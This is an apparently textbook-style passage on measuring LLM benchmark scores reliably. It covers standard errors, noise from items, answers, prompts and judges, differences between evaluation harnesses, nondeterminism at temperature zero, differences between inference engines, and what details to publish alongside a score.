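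But A and B were scored on the same items, and an item that both pass or both fail contributes nothing to the difference. A *paired comparison* therefore subtracts B's score from A's on each item. The result is +1 on 30 items, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 450. The mean is 10/500 = 0.02 and the mean square is 50/500 = 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error of the mean difference is √(0.0996/500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

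Pairing has removed almost half of the standard error without requiring more test data, but the comparison is still unresolved. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which includes zero. Looking only at the 50 items on which the models differ leads to the same conclusion. If neither model were better, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time.

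Miller gives a formula for the number of items such a test needs. With these rates of disagreement and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator would need about 1,950 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points.

Leaderboards often show only the two totals, and readers can't recover the 30 and the 20 from them. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Here that rule of thumb would give 1.7 or 1.8 points, a little above the true 1.4.

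### Noise from items and noise from answers

A score can differ from generalized accuracy because the test happened to contain easy items or because the model happened to answer well. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise; *item noise* and *answer noise* are plainer names. If pᵢ is the model's chance of passing item i, the variance of a single score splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

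Item noise is the variation in scores from question to question, and answer noise is the variation across repeated answers to the same question. Two tests with the same average score can have very different amounts of each. NIST describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question.

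If the model answers each item K times and the evaluator averages the results, the answer noise shrinks by a factor of K and the item noise stays the same. In Miller's example, where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Repetition helps more in paired comparisons. The same items tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the item noise but not the answer noise. Wang found that the remaining noise is usually mostly answer noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the item part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the answer part. The table shows Wang's estimates for two typical models near 50% on HumanEval.

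| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In the 500-item example, suppose three-quarters of the paired variance is answer noise. Averaging five answers per item would reduce the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 points, and the lead would be significant if it stayed at 2 points. The table of 380, 30, 20 and 70 can't show whether three-quarters is right, because with only one answer per item, a real difference between the models on an item looks the same as a lucky guess.

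Wang's finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reading code, item noise was larger than answer noise at a temperature of 0.2 but smaller at 0.8. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang didn't correct for shared sources. Averaging can also make tiny differences statistically significant, so an evaluator still has to decide how large a difference matters.

Agent scores contain a lot of answer noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds, at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each set of ten identical runs, the best score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. They calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures include only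 answer noise, because the tasks never changed. Nine runs can therefore support a claim about those 500 tasks, but a claim about fixing bugs in general must also account for item noise.

Repeated runs are still needed at a low temperature. The variation persisted even at temperature zero, partly because of small numerical differences in the software that runs the models. Changing the temperature can also change what the test measures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. Miller points out that a lower temperature may also merely turn answer noise into item noise, which repetition cannot remove.

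### Noise from prompts and judges

When an evaluator uses one prompt wording and one LLM judge, the score depends partly on both choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes counting these sources of error together with the others as *total evaluation error*.

The calculation uses a *mixed model*, which treats every single score as a sum. It starts from an overall average and adds an amount for the item, since some are harder, an amount for the wording of the prompt, and an amount for the judge, since some are stricter. Further amounts stand for combinations, such as a judge who is strict about one kind of item, and a remainder covers chance. The model treats the items, prompts and judges as random draws from larger sets and estimates how much each kind of amount varies. Leaving out the combinations, the variance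 of the average score is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(rest)/(number of scores)

for N items, P prompts and J judges.

Suppose differences in how strict the judges are account for 44% of the variance of a score. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms of the formula but does not change the judge term, so even an unlimited number of items would only reduce the standard error to √0.44, or about two-thirds, of its present size. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, naive standard errors, which omit the differences between judges and prompts, were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones.

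Adding items can make a naive interval more misleading. Messing used three judges, each with five prompts, to score 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. With 100 pairs, a naive 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 pairs, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's scores.

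Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After Messing added the noise from tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals are valid for measuring how these models do on these tasks in this scaffold, but they are much too narrow for judging which model is better at command-line work in general.

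Messing's larger intervals assume that judges are chosen at random, but evaluators use a few well-known models that may share the same faults. Averaging can't remove a bias that every judge has. Three judges are also too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary. If judges' strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

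The evaluator also has to decide which prompts to include. In the MMLU part of the study, Messing excluded a prompt that had no instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator who would never use such a prompt has no reason to include its effect.

The framework also leaves out a judge's tendency to favour particular models, such as its own, which matters a great deal when models are ranked against each other. It can't show whether the test items cover what they should. For example, a toxicity test without coded hate speech can give a precise score and still miss that kind of toxicity. Messing used only English tasks and models available over the internet. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work and publishes AILuminate, one of the benchmarks in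 the study.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the shop can pay for 1,000 scored answers. It could ask 1,000 different questions once each or 200 questions five times each. Random variation in the answers to a given question adds the same amount of noise under both plans, because that noise depends on the total number of answers. But 1,000 questions average out differences between questions much better. New questions are therefore better than repeats as long as good ones are available at little extra cost. Repeats make sense when the questions run out, when writing another one is expensive, or when only accuracy on the benchmark itself matters.

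An evaluator can use more prompts and judges without collecting more answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) describes assigning judges to items in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share of the test even with one verdict per item. The evaluator can rotate prompts in the same way.

The table applies the simplified formula to invented but plausible numbers. The standard deviation is 40 points for items, 25 for chance and 2 for prompts. For judges, it is zero on the multiple-choice test, which a program marks, and 4 on the judged test.

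| How the shop uses 1,000 answers | Standard error, multiple choice | Standard error, judged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items five times each, one prompt, one judge | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 items once each, one prompt, one judge | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 items once each, four prompts and four judges in rotation | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

On the multiple-choice test, using more items helps most, and rotating prompts helps less. On the judged test, adding judges helps most, because one judge's strictness accounts for 16 of the 22 units of variance in the second row. Messing's projections for real data fit this pattern. Wherever an LLM judge did the scoring, the largest reduction in variance came from using several judges. The second largest came from more items on AILuminate and from more prompts on Chatbot Arena. On MMLU, which needs no judge, dividing the calls according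 to the projections roughly halved the error for the same budget.

The priorities change again if the shop only wants to know which of two agents is better. A judge who marks both agents down equally doesn't affect the difference between them, provided the same judge scores both agents' replies to each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, keeps only the terms that can change the ranking, which are how much the gap between the agents varies from item to item, how much it varies from judge to judge, and the remaining random variation. More judges help if the judges disagree about which agent is better, but if they differ only in how generous they are, the shop can spend the money on items.

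Finding out which of these holds requires a pilot in which several judges score the same replies from both agents, and the agents answer some items more than once. Rotation alone isn't enough, because each reply gets only one verdict. For public benchmarks, old results may already provide part of the answer. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much a typical other agent's score would vary if its 40 tasks came from only a few projects. The predictions were within 3% of the measured effect for tasks from two, four or eight projects, and predictions based on three earlier submissions were nearly as accurate as those based on ten.

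## Evaluation harnesses and reproducing a score

A standard error covers only the sources of variation that an evaluator has allowed for, such as the choice of items or judges. It doesn't cover the differences that arise when another team runs the same test with different software. In 2023, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one program and 48.8% with another. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, and the gap must come from the programs.

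### What a harness does

An evaluation harness turns a file of items into a score and a log. Suppose the shop wants a small test of whether a model approves the right refunds. In pseudocode, the whole test could look like this:

```
items    = load("refund_requests", version = 3)
template = "{policy} {request} Approve the refund? Answer yes or no."
settings = {temperature: 0, max_tokens: 5}

for each item in items:
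    prompt = fill(template, item)
    id     = (model, prompt, settings, attempt_number)
    if id is in cache:
        reply = cache[id]
    else:
        reply = call(model, prompt, settings)
        cache[id] = reply
    answer = first_word(lowercase(reply))
    score  = 1 if answer == item.correct_answer, else 0
    log(item, prompt, settings, reply, answer, score)

report mean and standard error of the scores
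```

The first three lines and the scoring rule make up the *task definition*. For each item, the harness fills in the template to make the prompt. If the model is a chatbot, the harness or the model's own software also applies a *chat template*, which adds the markers that separate instructions, the user's message and the reply. The harness then sends the prompt to a company's hosted service or to an *inference engine*, the software that runs a model's weights to produce text. Finally, the harness scores the reply and writes everything to the log.

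The *cache* stores replies so that if a run crashes after 900 items, the evaluator doesn't have to pay for those replies again. It can also cause errors. If the attempt number were missing from the stored identifier, five attempts at an item would return the same reply five times, and the model would look perfectly consistent. If a company updates a model without changing its name, the cache will keep returning the old model's replies.

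Even this short program contains choices that a published description would probably leave out. The scorer rejects "Yes." because of the full stop. A model that explains its reasoning first will run out of tokens before it answers. Both would lower the score even if the model made no mistake about refunds.

### Three harnesses

Three widely used harnesses divide this work differently. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, makes the lm-evaluation-harness. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) makes HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes Inspect.

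| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an evaluator defines a test | A configuration file names the dataset, the prompt template, the type of request and the metric | A *scenario* supplies the items, an *adapter* turns them into prompts, and metrics score the replies | A short Python program combines a dataset, a *solver* and a scorer |
| What it suits best | Log-probabilities and short answers, especially from models with public weights | Running many models through one fixed set of tests | Agents that use tools in an isolated environment |
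| What it saves | Scores and, if the evaluator asks for them, each prompt and reply | Prompts, replies and scores for each item | A transcript of each attempt, including tool calls |

In the lm-evaluation-harness, the type of request determines whether the model writes an answer or the software compares the log-probabilities of given answers. Changing one line of the configuration can therefore change what the test measures. HELM's adapter makes it easy to give many models the same prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five example questions per subject for every model and the same prompts for all but Claude. It published all the prompts and predictions and compared the scores with those developers had reported.

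In Inspect, a solver is whatever produces the answer, from a single model call to a complete agent with its own scaffold. The evaluator can compare scaffolds by swapping the solver and keeping the same items and scorer. Because the solver can change, the name of an Inspect task doesn't identify the test unless the solver is also known.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing the claim another way

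Suppose the shop reports that its new agent resolves 76% of refund requests and the old one 60%. An outside team could check this in three ways.

Someone else could *rerun* the test with the shop's own code, items and models. If the result differs, something outside the code must have changed, such as the machine, a software library or the model offered under the same name. If the result matches, the shop reported its numbers honestly, but the score could still be wrong, because a rerun repeats any errors in the answer key.

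The team could *reimplement* the test by writing new code from the shop's description. If the scores then differ, one of the programs has an error or the description left out something important. Matching scores are better evidence than a successful rerun because two teams are less likely to make the same programming mistake, although both programs will still share any fault in the items.

Finally, the team could write new refund requests, recruit real customers and see whether the new agent still does better. It wouldn't expect to get 76% again, since this is a different test. But the shop's managers care most about this result, because they want to know which agent handles refunds better. The shop's original claim could pass or fail this check whether or not anyone can reproduce the 76%.

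### LLaMA 65B and the three versions of MMLU

The two scores for LLaMA 65B came to light through the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The leaderboard used the lm-evaluation-harness, and nobody had recognised that the harness's version of MMLU was a reimplementation. Users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores there were much lower than in the paper that introduced the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the LLaMA team had adapted code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, while the harness asked and scored the same questions differently.

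Hugging Face ran eight models through the Berkeley code, HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness. All three put five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differed. Only the Berkeley code and HELM began by naming the subject. HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the lm-evaluation-harness put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring rules differed more.

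| Program | What counts as a correct answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley code | The right letter is more probable than the other three letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 25.4% |
| HELM | The model writes the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% | 27.8% |
| lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 | The right letter and its full text together are more probable than the other three options | 48.8% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

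In one of Hugging Face's examples, the most probable next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the four answer letters. The Berkeley code ignores that word and gives the model a point if the right letter is more probable than the other three. HELM marks the answer wrong. This difference hardly mattered in practice, since the two programs' scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models. The solved examples probably taught the models to answer with a letter.

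Scoring the full text had a much larger effect. Compared with the Berkeley code, it lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points but raised the scores of three of the weakest models by 7 to 10 points. Those models had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they could sometimes identify the right answer but couldn't match it to its letter. LLaMA 65B's lead over Falcon-7B shrank from 38 points to 14, and Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA 65B. The prompts also differed, so the changes can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone, but the close match between the Berkeley and HELM scores suggests that small differences in wording had little effect.

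Hugging Face doesn't say which version is correct. Comparing only the letters may give weak models scores that are too high, while requiring a written letter can lower the score of a model that has learned the answer but not the format.

Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the Berkeley code. "MMLU, run with the lm-evaluation-harness" can therefore mean at least two different tests, depending on when someone downloaded the software. Readers can still tell which test produced the 48.8% only because Hugging Face's article lists the exact version of each program used.

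### The same settings in newer software

The problem continued after that fix. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through all three harnesses with the same stated settings: temperature zero, no example questions, 300 items and the same random seed. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

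| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | Not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

The difference between two scores on separate samples of 300 items has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. The harnesses may well have drawn different items, since each used its own sampling procedure. The main caveat, though, is that they measured different things. On TruthfulQA, the lm-evaluation-harness compared the log-probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect showed the model lettered options and compared the letters. Li and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the spread comes from prompts, chat templates or scorers without rewriting the tasks inside each harness.

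The description of HELM is uncertain. Li and colleagues write that its method, Multiple Choice Joint, ranks the options by log-probability, but Stanford CRFM describes Multiple Choice Joint as having the model write the letter. The comparison also used a version of Inspect from August 2024. The result is good evidence that "zero examples, temperature zero, 300 items" isn't enough to identify a test, but it doesn't measure how far the current releases disagree.

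In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used a single harness of their own, which let them change one setting at a time. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, varying the prompt, temperature, number of examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the 48 combinations of settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models, so an evaluator could have put any of them first by choosing a reasonable-looking setup.

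On TruthfulQA, the ranking was the same in all 12 combinations that used log-probabilities, while the 36 that used written answers gave four rankings. Choosing log-probabilities in advance would therefore have settled the order on that benchmark. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, both methods gave several rankings. Some of this instability may disappear with larger models. When Li and colleagues tried four of the setups on Qwen2.5-32B, its scores varied much less than the 7B model's on three benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA they still ranged over 63 points.

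Two programs can also report different numbers because they divide by different things. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If L is the sum of the negative log-probabilities and N is the length of the text, perplexity is

e^(L/N)

Some programs count N in tokens and others in words. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for the same predictions. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, while the older OPT-6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. The gap is larger for Llama because it splits the text into more tokens per word, about 1.28 compared with OPT's 1.05, as the ratio of the logarithms shows. Per-token perplexity makes a model that splits text into smaller pieces look better, since each piece is easier to predict. In a table that mixed the two measures, a model could look worse only because someone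 ran it in a different program.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Even a rerun with the same code at temperature zero can give different replies, because computers round numbers.

When a computer rounds each result, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added 4 + 4 first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at every step, and the rounding differences can change the final probabilities.

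These differences usually don't change which token the model picks, because the most probable token is far ahead of the next one. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies continued from different words, so everything after that point could differ too. Models that write long chains of reasoning encounter many such near-ties before they reach an answer.

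Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, GPU count and *batch size* (the number of prompps processed together). They used two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more digits than either.

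| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |

The figures are standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 setups, so the best and worst setups differed by more than this. The largest is from a test with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Changing the hardware and batch size at temperature zero therefore had about as much effect as drawing new random answers would have, although 12 setups give only a rough estimate. On the 500 problems of MATH500, most of the differences cancelled out.

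The length of DeepSeek's replies to the AIME problems also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Researchers who claim that a new method shortens a model's reasoning would first need to rule out this variation as the cause.

### What changes between two identical requests

Yuan and colleagues changed the setup on purpose, but a customer of a hosted model can send the same prompt twice and get different replies. A common explanation, which their paper also gives, is that a GPU does many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

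Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a model's replies to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server varies. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times gives exactly the same result every time, and according to the lab, none of the usual operations for producing text depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The order of additions does depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A server groups requests from different customers, and its routines split up long sums in whatever way is fastest for the number of requests in the group.

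This account fits Yuan and colleagues' data at least as well as their own explanation, because they varied batch size, among other things. Since the order of addition depends on batch size, programmers can write routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. If the order were random, only slower or more precise arithmetic would help.

Thinking Machines Lab did this and tested it by requesting 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. With the ordinary routines, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the new routines, all 1,000 replies were the same.

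The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular inference engine, have since built on the method. The fix makes results repeatable only on the same kind of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how they still depend on the chip's design, so a team with different GPUs may get different text. Customers of a hosted model also can't install the new routines on the company's servers.

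Identical text is very useful for finding bugs, since any change in the output must then come from a change in the code, but an evaluator may not need it to estimate accuracy. A repeatable run is still only one run. If several near-ties happened to go in the model's favor, they will go the same way every time the run is repeated. For estimating accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. If only one run at temperature zero is possible, they recommend FP32. They also offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32.

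### Does the inference engine matter?

Inference engines differ in more than rounding. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026) compared five ways of running three small models on six benchmarks. Three of the five used the same Hugging Face library, called directly, through a convenience function, or through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. The other two used the engines vLLM and Ollama. The table shows how far, on average, scores at temperature zero differed from those obtained by calling the library directly.

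| Model | Convenience function | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 points | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 points | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 points | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain ran the same weights in the same library, so its 4.9-point difference for Llama can't come from the arithmetic. Masoudian and colleagues attribute it to how LangChain builds the prompt. Ollama uses a converted copy of the weights and also handles prompts and tokens in its own way, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

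The study attributes the 2.5-point difference between vLLM and the library with Qwen to rounding in vLLM's routines. A simpler possible explanation is the *repetition penalty*, an engine setting that makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. In the study's list of default settings, the library's penalty is 1.1 for Qwen but 1.0, meaning none, for Llama and Gemma, while vLLM's is 1.0 for all three. The description of the temperature-zero test doesn't mention setting the penalty. If the defaults stayed in force, vLLM and the library would have differed only for Qwen, which is the pattern in the table. Qwen's average shift on factual tests across all engines also fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points in another part of the study, where every engine had a penalty of 1.1.

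The defaults also differ in more obvious ways. By default, vLLM ends a reply after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face library after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. Their default temperatures for Llama are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from "default settings" unless the evaluator also names the engine and its version.

Masoudian and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variation between engines under default settings remains at temperature zero with matched settings. The rest comes from random sampling and the defaults. The 39% is the ratio of two variances, 0.00074 to 0.00190. It is a rough estimate because the paper's standard deviations don't match those variances, and an unmatched repetition penalty would have inflated the 0.00074.

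An average shift also hides changes in individual answers that cancel out. At temperature zero or under other settings, up to 40% of Llama's TruthfulQA answers differed between the engines and the library, far more than its score changed. This matters to anyone who studies which questions a model gets wrong.

All three models are tiny by current standards, and the tests ran on one consumer GPU. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five engines with the Hugging Face library on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. According to Masoudian and colleagues, it found that scores depend on the engine at those sizes too.

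### A shared record for scores

If so many details can move a score, they need to travel with it. *Every Eval Ever* is both a format for doing this and a public collection of results. Each record is a structured text file with four required or recommended parts and an optional fifth:

- the source, including whether the model's developer or someone independent ran the test
- the model, and the service or inference engine that ran it
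- the settings, such as temperature and maximum length
- the results, with the metric, its range and whether higher or lower is better
- a linked file with the prompt, reply and score for each item

Converters fill in these records from the logs of HELM, Inspect and the lm-evaluation-harness. If a setting is unknown, its field stays blank instead of being filled with a default. The project also keeps conflicting results. For example, both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are valid records, and the harness field shows why they differ.

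By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 kinds of source. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all these tests would cost about $220,000 with a mid-priced model and an LLM judge. This estimate assumes short questions and excludes tests of agents, which would cost far more.

The collection also shows that most publishers disclose little about how they ran the model. When each kind of source is weighted equally, an average of only 23% of results include the temperature, 23% the maximum length and 27% the service that ran the model. When every result is weighted equally, 98% lack the service. Some of those results may not need it, because the format has a separate field for models that evaluators run on their own machines. A missing temperature, however, is a real omission if the model generated its answers.

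### Rerunning HELM's published results

Batzner and colleagues used the format to check whether they could reproduce HELM's official results. They reran three models with about 7 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores item by item. To ensure the items were the same, they matched them by a code calculated from the text of the prompt and the reference answer, not by their number in the list.

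This was essential for one benchmark, in which models judge whether two product listings describe the same thing. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 items with the same numbers but no items in common, so matching them by number would have compared answers to different questions. HELM had shuffled a table using a fixed random seed, which should give the same selection every time, but a newer version of pandas, a common library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order before the shuffle.

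In HELM's official run of a reasoning test, all the replies from the model Pythia-6.9B were empty and scored zero, while the rerun had real replies and some correct answers. The software was set to stop at the first line break, and every reply in the official run began with one, so the software deleted everything after it. Batzner and colleagues traced this to the service that ran the model, which was Together AI for the official run, whereas the rerun used the Hugging Face library. The researchers could see the empty replies in the shared record, but they needed HELM's own files and source code to find the cause.

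On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. Here no fault is needed to explain the difference, because the test uses a temperature of 1. If a model has probability p of passing an item, two independent runs agree when both pass or both fail, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The expected agreement between runs is 0.5 for p = 0.5 and about 0.92 for p = 0.04. A model that rarely answers correctly should therefore show about 92% agreement even if the rerun was perfect. The two runs also differed slightly, since the official files hold one reply per item and the rerun produced five.

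Some smaller differences remained, mostly with Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving software caused them but can't rule out differences in the weights, the number format or how the text was split into tokens.

### What to publish with a score

One official effort to standardise such details is NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, known as AI 800-2. The problems above suggest that a reader needs at least the following:

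- **Items:** the benchmark's version, a list or code identifying the exact items, and the reasons for leaving any out
- **Model:** its full name and version, the date of the run, and the hosted service or inference engine with its version; for a model run locally, also the number format, the hardware and the batch size
- **Prompts:** the complete text the model received, including example questions and the chat template
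- **Settings:** temperature, length limit, stopping rules, repetition penalty and every other setting, including those left at their defaults
- **Agents:** the scaffold, tools, environment and limits
- **Scoring:** the harness and its exact version, the rule for extracting answers, and the name and prompt of any LLM judge
- **Attempts:** how many there were, how the evaluator combined them, and what happened to errors, timeouts and empty replies
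- **Uncertainty:** the standard error, and whether it covers new items, new answers or both
- **Evidence:** the replies and scores for each item, or a reason for withholding them

Publishing everything risks contamination, and transcripts may contain private information or instructions for something dangerous. In such cases, an evaluator can still publish the settings and summary results.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a favourable setup. Li and colleagues propose a reporting card with many of these details, but they admit that a developer could try several setups and fill in the card only for the best one. A reader would also need to know which other setups the developer tried, and no harness records those automatically.

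### When the model is gone

If a company changes or withdraws a hosted model, anyone with a complete log can still check much of an earlier evaluation. They can apply a better extraction rule to the saved replies, have a different judge grade them, or remove items with faulty answer keys and recalculate the score.

A log contains replies only to the prompts that were sent, so researchers can't use it to test new wording, check for contamination with parallel items, or measure how much the answers vary over more attempts. They also can't recover log-probabilities that the service never returned. In an interactive test, they can replay a conversation only as it happened. If a new simulated customer asks what the order number means instead of giving it, the log won't contain the old agent's reply.

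A log also can't record what the company did behind its interface. The company may have added hidden instructions, switched to a lower-precision number format or updated the weights under the same model name. The date of a run helps only if the company has published a history of its changes.

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model with public weights can run it again, though a different GPU or engine may still change the score. A hosted model can become unavailable soon after its scores are published. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite*, published on 19 December 2023, included results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and OpenAI switched both models off in January 2024. Other researchers can still rescore any replies that Stanford saved, but they can't get new ones from either model.
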